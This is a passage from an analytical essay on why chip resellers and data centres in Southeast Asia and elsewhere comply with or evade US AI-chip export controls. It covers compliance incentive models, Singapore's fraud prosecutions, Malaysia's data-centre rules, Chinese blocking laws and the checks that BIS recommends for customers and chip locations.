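Here q is the probability that the firm loses its supply because of the deal, and V is the present value of the future profit it would then lose, with profits in later years counting for less. An operator that expects to earn $25 million a year indefinitely, and discounts future profits at 10 percent a year, has a V of $25 million/0.10, or $250 million.

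Suppose this operator can make $20 million from an illegal deal and no American authority can collect a fine from it, so p × F is zero. The operator should still refuse if the chance of being cut off is above 20/250, or 8 percent. If BIS could also collect a $200 million fine, and discovery always brought both penalties, the break-even chance would fall to 20/450, or about 4 percent.

| Firm with $20 million to gain | Fine it would actually pay | Future profit at stake | Break-even chance of losing both |
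|---|---|---|---|
| Established operator beyond the reach of US courts | None | $250 million | 8 percent |
| Established operator with assets in the US | $200 million | $250 million | 4.4 percent |
| Operator that expects to close after three years | None | $62 million | 32 percent |
| Shell company set up for one deal | $50,000 | None | Never reached |

The third row uses the same $25 million a year but stops after three years. It shows how much the argument depends on a firm's expectations. An operator that thinks the US government will cut off its country next year anyway has little future business to protect.

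BIS can threaten companies abroad directly, without anyone having to extradite a director or seize a bank account. Data centres that keep serving large Chinese tenants without a licence after the November rule's 90-day deadline face what BIS calls "future export restrictions". Foreign companies involved in evasion risk being added to the Entity List.

Nvidia can cut off a customer even faster, because it can act on suspicion alone. That probably makes q higher than p. But acting on suspicion also catches honest firms, and a firm that may lose its supply whatever it does gains less by obeying. If honest operators face a 5 percent chance of being cut off by mistake, the chance for an operator that breaks the rules has to reach 13 percent before refusing the deal is more profitable than taking it. Nobody has published how many of the customers missing from Nvidia's white list had done anything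 wrong. Those customers can reapply, which still preserves some reward for good conduct.

The gain from diversion can also grow. Sputnik's *媒体：英伟达要求数据中心客户减少对华业务* (2026), a Russian state agency's Chinese-language summary of the *Financial Times* report, gives October prices for a rack-scale set of Nvidia's B300 chips of about $600,000 on the international market and $2.8 million in China. At those prices, an operator would make $20 million, before expenses, by diverting about nine sets. Diverting a hundred would make it $220 million, and the deal would look bad only if the operator expected more than an 88 percent chance of losing its $250 million business. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, says some buyers take the risk because of the Chinese price. Scarcity in China caused the price difference, according to the same report, so an effective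 chokepoint also raises the reward for evading it.

### Who should comply

If dependence on American supply and finance decides whether companies comply, established operators should mostly obey and companies created for a single deal should not. The same company might also obey while it expands and take more risks once it expects to close or lose its supply. Fear of fines would produce a similar pattern, since established firms also have more assets to seize. The two explanations differ for a large operator with no American assets, which has no reason to fear fines but still has a strong reason to obey because it needs the next shipment.

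The charges over Supermicro's servers are a difficult case for both. The company had enormous future business at stake, yet prosecutors have charged its co-founder and others with smuggling about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers into China. The main defendant has pleaded not guilty, and Supermicro itself is not a defendant. If the charges prove true, the theory may still hold, because V belongs to the company, while the people who arrange a deal, such as salespeople on commission, may care more about this year's sales.

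A shell company that isn't on Nvidia's list of approved buyers can also get chips by having an approved buyer purchase them on its behalf. Whether the approved buyer agrees depends on what it has to lose and how likely it thinks Nvidia is to notice.

### Whether suppliers want to police their sales

Nvidia earns its normal profit on a chip whether the chip stays in Johor or goes on to Shenzhen, so critics doubt that it will look hard for violations. Some evidence supports them. Tahir (2026), in *NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing Terms*, relays a February Reuters report that Nvidia was resisting licence terms for its H200 chips, including a requirement to know its customers. The white list also followed pressure from Washington, according to both accounts of it.

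However, Nvidia has less to gain from smuggling than one might expect from the price of its chips in China. When a set of chips bought for $600,000 sells there for $2.8 million, the smugglers keep the difference. And while Nvidia can sell everything it makes, it loses little by refusing a doubtful buyer, because another buyer will take the same chips. If supply caught up with demand, a refused order would be a lost sale, and Nvidia would have a stronger financial reason not to police its customers than it did in 2026.

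The role of political pressure is consistent with the theory, because Farrell and Newman expect a state to act through a hub that it can compel. Washington cannot easily inspect hundreds of Asian resellers, but it can put pressure on Nvidia, which can inspect or drop them. This also means that dependence is not separate from punishment. Resellers may obey for fear of losing supply from Nvidia, while Nvidia acts for fear of what Congress and BIS might do to it.

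### Whether customers can leave

V is the difference between what an operator earns with American chips and what it could earn without them. If the operator in the example could make $150 million of its $250 million with other hardware, it would have only $100 million at stake, and the break-even chance would rise from 8 to 20 percent. The same export controls cover advanced chips from other American designers, such as AMD, so the main alternative is Huawei's Ascend series.

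Huawei is trying to sell abroad. In June 2026 it was still only considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin America, according to Patrick (2026) in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*. By 30 November its cloud division was offering overseas customers a service that runs on clusters of its Ascend 950, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). But the service rents out computing time, so Huawei Cloud may be as much a competitor as a supplier to an independent data centre in Johor.

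Malaysia is a better test, because the government itself would be the customer. *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reports that it was evaluating Huawei's Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million). The state-linked company Telekom Malaysia manages the project. As of early September, the government had not announced a supplier, and the number of chips was unclear. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* describes the project as the first known case of a foreign government opting for Chinese accelerators over American ones, which is rather strong, because Malaysia was still evaluating the chips.

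For now, operators can switch to Chinese chips only to a limited extent. Huawei's accelerators remain well behind Nvidia's, as Сизов (2026) notes in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, a Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg report on Malaysia. Chinese customers are also competing for the supply. In July a technology executive told the *Financial Times* that all the domestic suppliers had sold out, according to Tom's Hardware. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek was reportedly ordering 160,000 Ascend chips for one data centre in Inner Mongolia, at an estimated cost of $2.56 billion, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026). That is about five times the budget of the whole Malaysian project. Switching may not free an operator from US law either, because chips made with American technology can fall under the foreign direct product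 rule even when a Chinese company designs them.

So the evidence up to early December 2026 is mostly of offers, bids and evaluations. There is little sign that independent data centres outside China are replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's in large numbers, and V is probably still high for most of them.

Operators whose tenants are mostly Chinese depend on Chinese demand as well as American supply. A Singaporean group quoted by Sputnik said that cloud providers would struggle to meet Nvidia's 51 percent rule because non-Chinese customers are hard to find outside the United States, and that strict enforcement would hurt business. If obeying Nvidia means losing most of its tenants, the business an operator keeps by obeying may be worth little. Chinese tenants are also the most likely to accept Huawei's chips, since Chinese developers already have reasons to adapt their software to those chips.

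Repeated use of a chokepoint may weaken it over time. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected lopsided networks to even out as new connections filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman dispute their view of globalisation, but also warn of the "potential overuse" of chokepoints. China has moved furthest away from American supply. It banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres in 2025, and later refused to let its companies buy the H200s that Washington had agreed to sell them.

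American officials seem to take the risk seriously in other countries too. Huawei is competing to build an AI data centre for the Egyptian government, and Сизов reports that this prompted the Trump administration to work on a rival offer. Egypt has gained some bargaining power before buying any Huawei chips. Malaysian companies may hope for the same, but the licence requirement BIS imposed in November puts them at a disadvantage to American competitors in Johor.

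## The view that the home government decides

An operator in Johor needs Nvidia for its next chips, but it needs the Malaysian authorities to approve its site, grant tax incentives and issue visas to its engineers. Only Malaysian police can arrest its managers in Malaysia. On this view, a firm follows its home government. American controls change the firm's conduct if that government adopts them, helps American investigators or makes clear that it won't tolerate evasion. If the government is indifferent, the controls affect only firms that have something to lose in the United States. If it objects, a firm may be unable to obey both countries' laws.

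The condition for complying can take this into account:

G < p × F + q × V + h × H − b × B

Here h is the chance that the home government punishes the firm for making the forbidden deal, and H is the firm's loss from that punishment. The last term counts in favor of the deal, where b is the chance that some government punishes the firm for refusing it and B is the resulting loss.

The operator in the earlier example stands to gain $20 million from a deal, has $250 million of future business at risk and faces no American fine. If it puts the chance of losing its supply at 5 percent, its expected loss is $12.5 million and the deal is worth making. A 10 percent chance that its own government will close a site worth $100 million raises the expected loss to $22.5 million, so it should refuse. But if refusing carries a 10 percent chance of losing $60 million of business in China, accepting avoids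 an expected loss of $6 million. This reduces the deal's net expected loss to $16.5 million, so the deal is worth making again.

A home government can also imprison the person who arranged the deal, which neither BIS nor Nvidia can easily do. This power matters most for deals made through shell companies.

### Whether one country may regulate conduct in another

International lawyers distinguish the power to make rules from the power to enforce them. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. A BIS officer therefore cannot search a data centre in Johor unless Malaysia agrees, and the end-use checks the bureau relies on need the host country's cooperation.

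The court left states much freer to make laws about events abroad. Most lawyers now think such a law needs a recognised link to the state that makes it, such as an offender who is its national, or conduct that has substantial effects on its territory or threatens its security.

The EAR rely mainly on the origin of the goods and technology, which is not one of the usual links. Defenders of the American position reply that the United States need not sell its technology at all, so it may attach conditions to the sale. They can also appeal to security. *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a note for the American Society of International Law, records that BIS justified the October 2022 rule as protecting national security and foreign policy interests. Critics answer that a chip has no nationality, and that a Malaysian company that rents a server to a Chinese one threatens American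 security only through a long chain of events.

The European Community made the first of these objections in 1982. That June the Reagan administration widened an embargo on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to include European companies that had American owners or used American technology. A Dutch court ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver its goods, because it found no recognised link that justified applying the embargo in the Netherlands. The French government ordered Dresser France, another American-owned firm, to ship its compressors, and when it did, the United States barred it from receiving American goods. The United States lifted the embargo in November.

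Firms' response to the embargo is probably the best historical evidence for the home-government view, because firms with a great deal to lose in the United States still obeyed their home governments, which could compel them. But Britain, France, Italy and West Germany all opposed the embargo, and American turbine parts had already reached Europe. Malaysia alone has much less bargaining power than those four countries together, and its operators still need most of the chips they plan to install.

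No court is likely to settle the question for chips. China asked for consultations at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, but its appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019, and the United States insists that it alone may judge its security interests. So in practice an operator has to work out which side its own government will take.

### Singapore punishes the lie

Singapore does not enforce *unilateral* export controls, which another country adopts on its own rather than through the United Nations or an international agreement. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), a statement of 12 November, repeats this position but adds that companies should still take such controls into account, and that the government does not condone using fraud to get round them. A Singaporean court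 may therefore punish a reseller for lying to its supplier, although it will not punish the reseller for breaking the EAR.

A reseller that hides a Chinese customer can hardly avoid lying to its supplier. Suppliers such as Dell and Supermicro ask who will use the servers because American law makes it risky not to, and the reseller has to name somebody else. Under Singapore's Penal Code, fraud by false representation carries up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors don't have to show that anybody broke an American rule.

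Singapore's authorities have used this approach in a case that began with an anonymous tip. In March 2025 K Shanmugam, then the law minister, told reporters that servers made by Dell and Supermicro had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips. Singapore had asked Malaysia and the United States to help find out whether the servers had gone further (Gao and Hawkins, 2025, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*).

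Three of the defendants held senior posts at the Aperia Group, a set of Singaporean technology companies. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 they told Dell, Supermicro and the Taiwanese company Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers they were buying. The headquarters test also took effect in November 2023, though that may be a coincidence. A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Supermicro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that police have also frozen a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

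AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that prosecutors had charged five people and six companies by 13 November 2026. The latest defendant, Shi Bingzhe, faces 41 charges over 41 transactions in which two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from an Aperia company. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison and a fine of S$500,000. If these were AI servers of the kind that usually travels through Malaysia, worth $350,000 or more each, the total would exceed $320 million. These are still allegations, but the defendants are within the court's reach, while smugglers overseas are often beyond the reach of American prosecutors.

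Fraud law leaves a gap because it applies only when someone has lied. A Singaporean cloud company that tells its supplier it will rent servers to anyone who pays, and then rents them to a Chinese tenant, has not deceived anyone. It may now need an American licence, but Singapore has no evident reason to prosecute it.

Singapore's customs officers also see little of the trade. Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, but a minister told Parliament in February 2025 that chips physically delivered there made up less than 1 percent of the company's revenue. The other chips billed to Singapore went elsewhere without passing through the country. The government can question the directors of a company that places such orders and read the company's email, but it cannot inspect the goods.

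Whether Singapore acted on its own initiative is disputed. In January 2025 American lawmakers urged strict licensing for countries unwilling to crack down on shipments to China, and named Singapore in their letter. Singapore opened its investigation in February and charged three men on the 27th. The government says that the anonymous tip it received did not come from any country and that no country asked for the investigation. *Singapore did its part in this Nvidia chips controversy* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, argues that the government investigated diligently and acted where the evidence justified it. The government's account may be true and American pressure may still have mattered, because ministers who had just seen their country named in Washington had good reason to take the tip seriously.

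Singapore's government has been fairly open about its interest. The minister who gave Parliament the delivery figures said that the national interest lay in both secure access to leading-edge technology and an honest business environment. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that, after BIS released the November 2026 rule, two ministries said they were exploring with American officials how to arrange "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) adds that the two governments agreed to keep communicating about their investigations.

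By 24 November the government had gone a little further in its public statements. *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026) reports remarks by the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, on a visit to Canberra, to the effect that Singapore was working with the US on enforcing chip export controls. These remarks can be consistent with the statement of 12 November, because sharing information with American investigators is not the same as enforcing American rules, though the difference is small for a reseller with something to hide.

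### Malaysia and its data centres

Malaysia has gone further than Singapore and written part of the American policy into its own law. Since July 2025 a company has needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act to export high-performance AI chips of American origin or to move them through the country. If the chips are not on Malaysia's list of strategic goods, a company that knows or suspects misuse must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. According to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, the controls followed pressure from Washington.

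The permit covers only chips that move, so a server that stays in Johor does not need one, even if engineers in Hangzhou use it. This limit became awkward in November 2026, after press reports that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, might have channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November that the government had no plans to investigate. He could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the chips for use in its own data centres.

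The government's position then changed quickly:

| November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12th | Johari says Malaysia is considering a law to monitor data centres, and has no plans to investigate Speedmatrix |
| 13th | The trade ministry says it is checking with customs whether chips have left the country |
| 16th | BIS releases its rule, which names Malaysia as a diversion risk |
| 18th | Johari says operators should comply with the rule; Reuters reports that Malaysia is investigating Speedmatrix |
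| 24th | Malaysia prepares to advise operators to shut out seven companies newly on the Entity List |

The law that Malaysia is considering would require applicants planning a data centre to disclose its operator, its location and the number of chips they intend to bring in. The government could then check these disclosures against customs records. As Johari describes it, the law would not limit who may rent the chips.

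On 18 November Johari also said that the government would pass the US requirements on to all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had clarified them. But he had seen no evidence that tenants in Malaysia had reexported chips against US rules, and he wanted shipping documents before accusing anyone, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

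The advice of 24 November is stricter in one respect than American law. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority intended to tell operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to the seven companies, which BIS had listed over the risk of diversion. A listing on the Entity List restricts the supply of controlled goods but does not by itself forbid anyone to rent space to a listed company. The advice does not have the force of law, but an operator that hopes for approval of its next project would be unwise to ignore the agency that promotes and approves investment.

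Malaysia has a lot of investment to protect. Data centres have attracted nearly $100 billion since 2021. AsiaOne's *Data centre boom powers Malaysia's Q3 GDP to 5.5% expansion, DOSM says* (2026) describes them as a main driver of growth in the third quarter of 2026, through construction, electronics manufacturing and digital services. In the first nine months of the year, the country approved investments of 350.4 billion ringgit ($85.6 billion) across all industries. Foreign investment made up 60.6 percent of that and was 40.7 percent higher than in the same months of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia's approved investments rise 20.7 pct in first 9 months of 2026* (2026).

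These figures can support opposite predictions. A government that wants to fill its data centres has a reason to leave Chinese tenants alone, and The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) identifies projects that depend on Chinese demand as the most exposed to the American restrictions. But if the government also wants to build more data centres, it needs chips that require American licences. Only 55 of the 117 approved projects were operating in November. For the rest, losing American supply would probably be worse than losing some Chinese customers. Malaysia as a whole is in much the same position as an operator that plans to expand.

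### Taiwan, the Gulf and the other named countries

Taiwan has the clearest reason of its own to restrict the trade, because China claims the island and threatens it with force. Its government already required permits for exports of strategic high-tech goods. In June 2025 it added Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and several hundred other parties to its list of entities that exporters may not supply without permission. A Taiwanese server maker that sells to Huawei can now face Taiwanese as well as American penalties. Despite its strong motive, Taiwan acted years after the United States, which had listed Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, and only after the discovery that TSMC-made chips had reached Huawei.

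In the United Arab Emirates, the state is hard to separate from the main buyer of AI chips, G42. The chairman of this Abu Dhabi technology group, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the Emirati government promised to align its national security regulations with American ones and to protect American technology against diversion. That November, the US Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions. It authorised the same number for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company.

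The Gulf governments gave assurances and received chips, whereas Malaysia adopted its permit requirement and was nevertheless on the list of risky countries sixteen months later. Other governments may conclude that making a deal directly with Washington would help them more than passing their own law.

Thailand's first response to the November rule was close to the American position. Kirida Bhaopichitr, a vice minister for commerce, said that Thailand did not want to be a hub for sending these goods on to China and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia was more cautious in public. It was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it might affect investment. But Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* that Indonesian officials had already raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary in an inquiry that the FBI requested.

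Brazil, the only one of the five countries outside Southeast Asia, adopted its Economic Reciprocity Law in April 2025. The law lets the government restrict imports or suspend trade concessions and intellectual property obligations in response to another country's unilateral measures. This gives the government bargaining power, but the law does not require Brazilian data centres to disregard the EAR.

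### Pressure from China

An intermediary may also have to take the Chinese government into account, particularly if it has staff, assets or a parent company in China. Eco-Business' opinion article *The US-China AI chip war* describes two dilemmas for Southeast Asian countries: whose technology to align with, and how to prevent illegal diversion. For some firms, these dilemmas mean that obeying one law requires breaking another.

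China's commerce ministry issued a *blocking law*, one that forbids firms to obey another country's restrictions, in January 2021. The European Union has an older one against certain American sanctions. The Chinese rules cover foreign laws that stop Chinese citizens or companies from trading normally with a third country. A Chinese company that encounters such a restriction must report it within 30 days. The ministry may then issue an order forbidding compliance, and a Chinese company that loses money because somebody disobeyed it may sue for compensation.

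The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which followed in June 2021, is broader. Its Article 12 forbids any organisation or individual to carry out or help carry out discriminatory restrictions that a foreign state has placed on Chinese citizens and organisations. The victim may again sue in a Chinese court. The government may also freeze the assets of those it considers responsible for such restrictions, refuse them visas and ban dealings with them.

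A Malaysian operator that evicts a tenant from Shenzhen to satisfy BIS might therefore be liable in China. A Chinese court's judgment matters little to a company whose only assets are in Johor, but a good deal to one with assets in China, such as a server maker with a factory near Shanghai.

In May 2025 the Chinese commerce ministry applied this reasoning to chips. BIS had issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American export controls. The ministry replied that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the American measures might be violating the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. The warning concerned firms that refuse Chinese chips, but the wording of Article 12 could also cover a reseller that declines to supply Nvidia's chips to a Chinese buyer.

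Chinese companies have begun to use Article 12 in court. The Nanjing Maritime Court handled a claim against a foreign customer that had withheld payment because of sanctions, and the parties settled. There is no well-known case against a chip reseller or cloud provider for turning away a Chinese customer. Beijing has reason to hold back, because Chinese AI companies rent computing power from these foreign firms, and a provider that fears being sued for ending a Chinese contract may not sign one. A firm can also say that it refused for commercial reasons, which is difficult to disprove. So b × B is probably small for most independent operators outside China.

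### Whether the cause is really in Washington

The November rule makes American pressure on other governments explicit. BIS states that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". The department may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower standing for the country in the export control system, as well as measures against the foreign firms involved. Import restrictions could hurt exporters that do not deal in AI chips, such as a Malaysian furniture maker, so the threat gives them a reason to ask their government to act against smugglers.

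Much of the evidence fits the idea that home governments pass on US pressure. Malaysia's permit requirement followed demands from Washington. Over six days, its minister went from seeing no applicable law to telling operators to comply, and BIS released its rule during that time. The FBI asked for the Indonesian inquiry, and the Gulf states gave their assurances as part of negotiations over chips. Among these countries, only Taiwan has an obvious security interest in keeping advanced chips from China regardless of what the United States wants, and it too acted late.

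The November sequence is not conclusive, because the Megaspeed reports came out just before the rule. Malaysia had started its customs checks on the 13th, three days before BIS acted. A government embarrassed by the press might have opened an investigation even without the rule.

Foreign governments also have some say in which American export controls survive, because their opposition can help to defeat a rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from American partners and allies as well as industry.

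Even where the United States supplied the motive, the home government may still decide the result. American prosecutors could not have frozen a bungalow in Singapore on their own authority, and the FBI needed Indonesian officials to raid an office in Indonesia. If those governments had refused to help, American pressure would have reached far fewer people. A useful test of this view is whether a firm changes its behavior when its government acts and American policy stays the same.

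| Comparison | If the home government decides | If American pressure on firms decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving Malaysia and Thailand after Malaysia's 2025 permit rule | A larger fall in Malaysia | Similar changes in both |
| Large Chinese tenants in Malaysia after the November rule's deadline, with no Malaysian law on tenants | Many operators keep them without a licence | Most operators apply for a licence or drop them |
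| Local prosecutions if the United States relaxes its controls | They continue | They make little difference, because firms relax too |

The first comparison works best for the year from July 2025. After that, Nvidia's list of approved buyers affected Malaysian customers especially badly, so either the list or the Malaysian rule could explain a fall in shipments. Smugglers might also have moved from Malaysia to Thailand, in which case the rule would have changed the route without reducing the total. To check this, researchers would have to compare customs data for the whole region, despite the problems with how those data record origin and destination.

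For the second, the date to watch is 17 February 2027, when the 90 days run out for data centres that already serve large Chinese tenants. Malaysian law does not yet stop operators from renting to such tenants. Johari has told operators to comply, which weakens the test somewhat, but an operator that expects only disapproval from its own government will have to decide mainly by what it fears from BIS and Nvidia.

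## The view that intermediaries act on what they can see

A Malaysian operator that wants to comply by 17 February has to work out which of its tenants are Chinese. It can easily recognise the local branch of a famous Chinese internet company, but will find it much harder to tell whether an eighteen-month-old Singaporean company that rents 900 H100s and pays on time is Chinese.

On this view, most intermediaries respond to what they know about a customer, what it would cost to learn more, and whether knowing more would create liability, rather than obeying or defying the controls on principle. A firm usually sees a customer with some small chance of being a front, whereas the other explanations mostly assume that it can recognise a forbidden deal. Suppose the operator with $250 million of future business has a 10 percent chance of losing it if it serves a front. If the customer is certainly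 a front, the expected loss is $25 million, and the operator should refuse a deal worth $20 million. If the customer has a 2 percent chance of being a front, the expected loss is only $500,000, and the operator will accept without much thought.

### When a firm "knows"

Under BIS's standing advice to exporters, an annex to the EAR, a seller may generally rely on what the customer tells it unless there is a warning sign. If there is one, the seller has to ask about it. If the answer doesn't remove the concern, the seller should drop the deal or put the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application. The seller also may not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff never to ask where servers will go.

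Noticing a warning sign therefore gives a seller new duties. Suppose a clerk reads a customer's Chinese-language website and finds a parent company in Shenzhen. The firm now has knowledge, and without a licence it must refuse the sale. If the clerk had read only the English version, BIS would have to show that the firm had avoided learning the truth.

BIS can also expand what firms are expected to know by publishing information. In 2025 it issued guidance that certain Huawei chips had probably been made in breach of the EAR. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes the guidance as conferring the bureau's own knowledge on industry. Another law firm alert, Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, predicts more cases in which BIS argues that a firm must have been aware of a high probability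 of a violation.

Ignorance protects a supplier more under some rules than others. Under BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a cloud provider would train an AI model for a Chinese company and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Few suppliers learn what a tenant's model is for. The November 2026 rule has no purpose test, so above its threshold, knowing that the users are Chinese companies is enough. Morrison Foerster notes that only the supplier's knowledge at the time of the transaction counts.

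Ignorance gives a cloud provider even less protection against losing its supply of chips. BIS warned in the same policy statement that it may put a foreign company on the Entity List for training such models "even where no violation of the EAR occurs", so a provider with a good defence against a fine could still be unable to buy more chips.

### The warning signs

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives sellers of AI chips eleven warning signs of diversion, in addition to the bureau's general list for all exporters.

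| Warning sign | Honest customer that might show it |
|---|---|
| Never received advanced chips before October 2022 | Almost any new AI company |
| Received some before then, and far more since | An established cloud provider that is growing |
| Gives only a home address for an order too large for personal use | A start-up whose founder works from home |
| Has little presence online, or its English website differs from its other versions | A company that finds customers through personal contacts |
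| Cannot or will not give an installation address or the location of its ultimate parent | A buyer still choosing a data centre |
| Names a recipient in an unrelated business, such as a freight forwarder | A buyer that uses a forwarder to import goods |
| Shares an address, or nearly, with a party on a US restricted list | A tenant in a large office tower |
| Names an end user at a law office, virtual office or shipping company | A newly registered subsidiary |
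| Has an address in a country that already requires a licence | A buyer whose supplier has applied for one |
| Uses a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling or space | A site still under construction |
| Rents out computing and cannot confirm that its users have no Chinese headquarters | A provider that sells through other cloud companies |

The first two signs fit most of the industry. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a month after the controls, and companies everywhere then began to buy AI chips or bought many more. A seller that questioned every customer showing either sign would question nearly all its customers. Only the last sign concerns who uses rented chips.

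BIS also recommends that sellers check new customers and cloud providers, particularly those outside a group of countries that are close US partners. It advises sellers to look up when the customer was incorporated, trace its ownership and obtain a signed statement of who will use the chips and for what. The data centre should confirm in writing that the user may operate there. BIS calls it good practice to visit the site or send an independent auditor. *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes most of this as familiar advice, now aimed at advanced chips.

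BIS says that data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of such servers deserve extra scrutiny. Ten megawatts is enough to run roughly 7,600 H100s, about ten times the number that a Chinese tenant may now rent without a licence. A seller that scrutinised only data centres above 10 megawatts would miss many sites that the November rule covers.

### Tracing owners

The November rule requires data centres to make the ownership check, which was previously only advised. BIS places the same duty on foreign chip factories and chip exporters. All of them have to look for control as well as ownership.

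This inquiry is wider than the licence requirement, which depends only on where companies have their headquarters. Suppose an engineer in Shenzhen personally owns all of a Singaporean company that runs its business from Singapore. The company has no Chinese parent and perhaps no Chinese headquarters, so the licence requirement may not apply. But the operator still has to find the engineer and then decide whether somebody in China really runs the company.

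Control is harder to find than ownership. Shareholder registers don't show whether a lender can replace a company's directors, or whether a cloud company's only customer decides what the company buys. A *nominee shareholder* holds shares in their own name for someone else, so even an accurate register can be misleading about who really owns a company.

### What other checks can find

Resellers and cloud providers can look at more than registers, but each check answers only part of the question.

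| Check | Who can make it | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership records | Both | A Chinese parent, or directors who also run a listed company | Nominees, side agreements and owners in countries with closed registers |
| Source of payment | Both | A payer that isn't the customer | Money that the hidden customer first lent to the front |
| Site visit | Both | An empty room, or too little power for the order | Servers that leave after the visit, and people who log in from elsewhere |
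| Usage patterns | Cloud provider | A large training run by a supposed web shop | The identity of whoever ordered the run |
| Login locations | Cloud provider | Connections from Chinese networks | Engineers who connect through a computer in another country |

The cloud provider can see the most, because it can observe its tenants' activity every day. Training a large model typically keeps many chips close to full load for weeks, whereas demand from the users of a finished model rises and falls with the time of day. The provider can detect this difference from power use and network traffic without reading the tenant's data. But it can't identify a Chinese tenant in Johor from the daily timing of use, because Malaysia, Singapore and China share the same time zone.

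A provider that looks more closely at what its customers are doing may break its promises of confidentiality. Companies rent computing on the understanding that the provider won't inspect their work, and many encrypt it. An honest Japanese drug company might well leave a provider that insisted on knowing what the company's model was for.

A reseller has a few weeks at most to assess a buyer, and usually sees an order form, a bank transfer and perhaps the buyer's premises. But it can check before shipping anything, when it would lose only the sale by refusing. A cloud provider that discovers after six months that a customer is a front company has to remove that paying customer and find another.

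### Checks as a condition of a licence

BIS made customer checks a condition for some licences in January 2026, when it allowed case-by-case review of sales to China and Macau. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. The applicant must obtain a description of how the recipient screens its customers to prevent military users and other prohibited parties from accessing the chips remotely. The applicant must also describe the site's physical security and list any intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Iran and four other countries.

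BIS asks for much stronger proof about the chips than about the customers. An independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the deal must test samples from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance. The applicant passes on what the recipient tells it about remote users, although BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. That presumably covers only the form, because 17 minutes is too short to trace a list of cloud customers.

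The reward for checking goes to companies that export from the United States. BIS kept a presumption of denial for reexports to China, so a reseller in Singapore could make the same checks and still expect BIS to refuse a license. If its customer is openly Chinese, the reseller gains little from screening well and may be tempted to hide the customer.

### Checking where the chip is

*Location verification* uses a chip's response time to limit where it could be. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware. The computer then times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the signal must travel both ways, a reply that reaches Singapore within 5 milliseconds of the request means the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. That rules out Shenzhen, about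 2,600 kilometres away, but not Johor. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because network congestion also causes delay.

BIS did not ask for such a test in its May 2025 guidance or its January 2026 conditions, which both rely on addresses, signed statements and inspections. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require one. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification for exported AI chips, and it required licence holders to report chips found in the wrong place.

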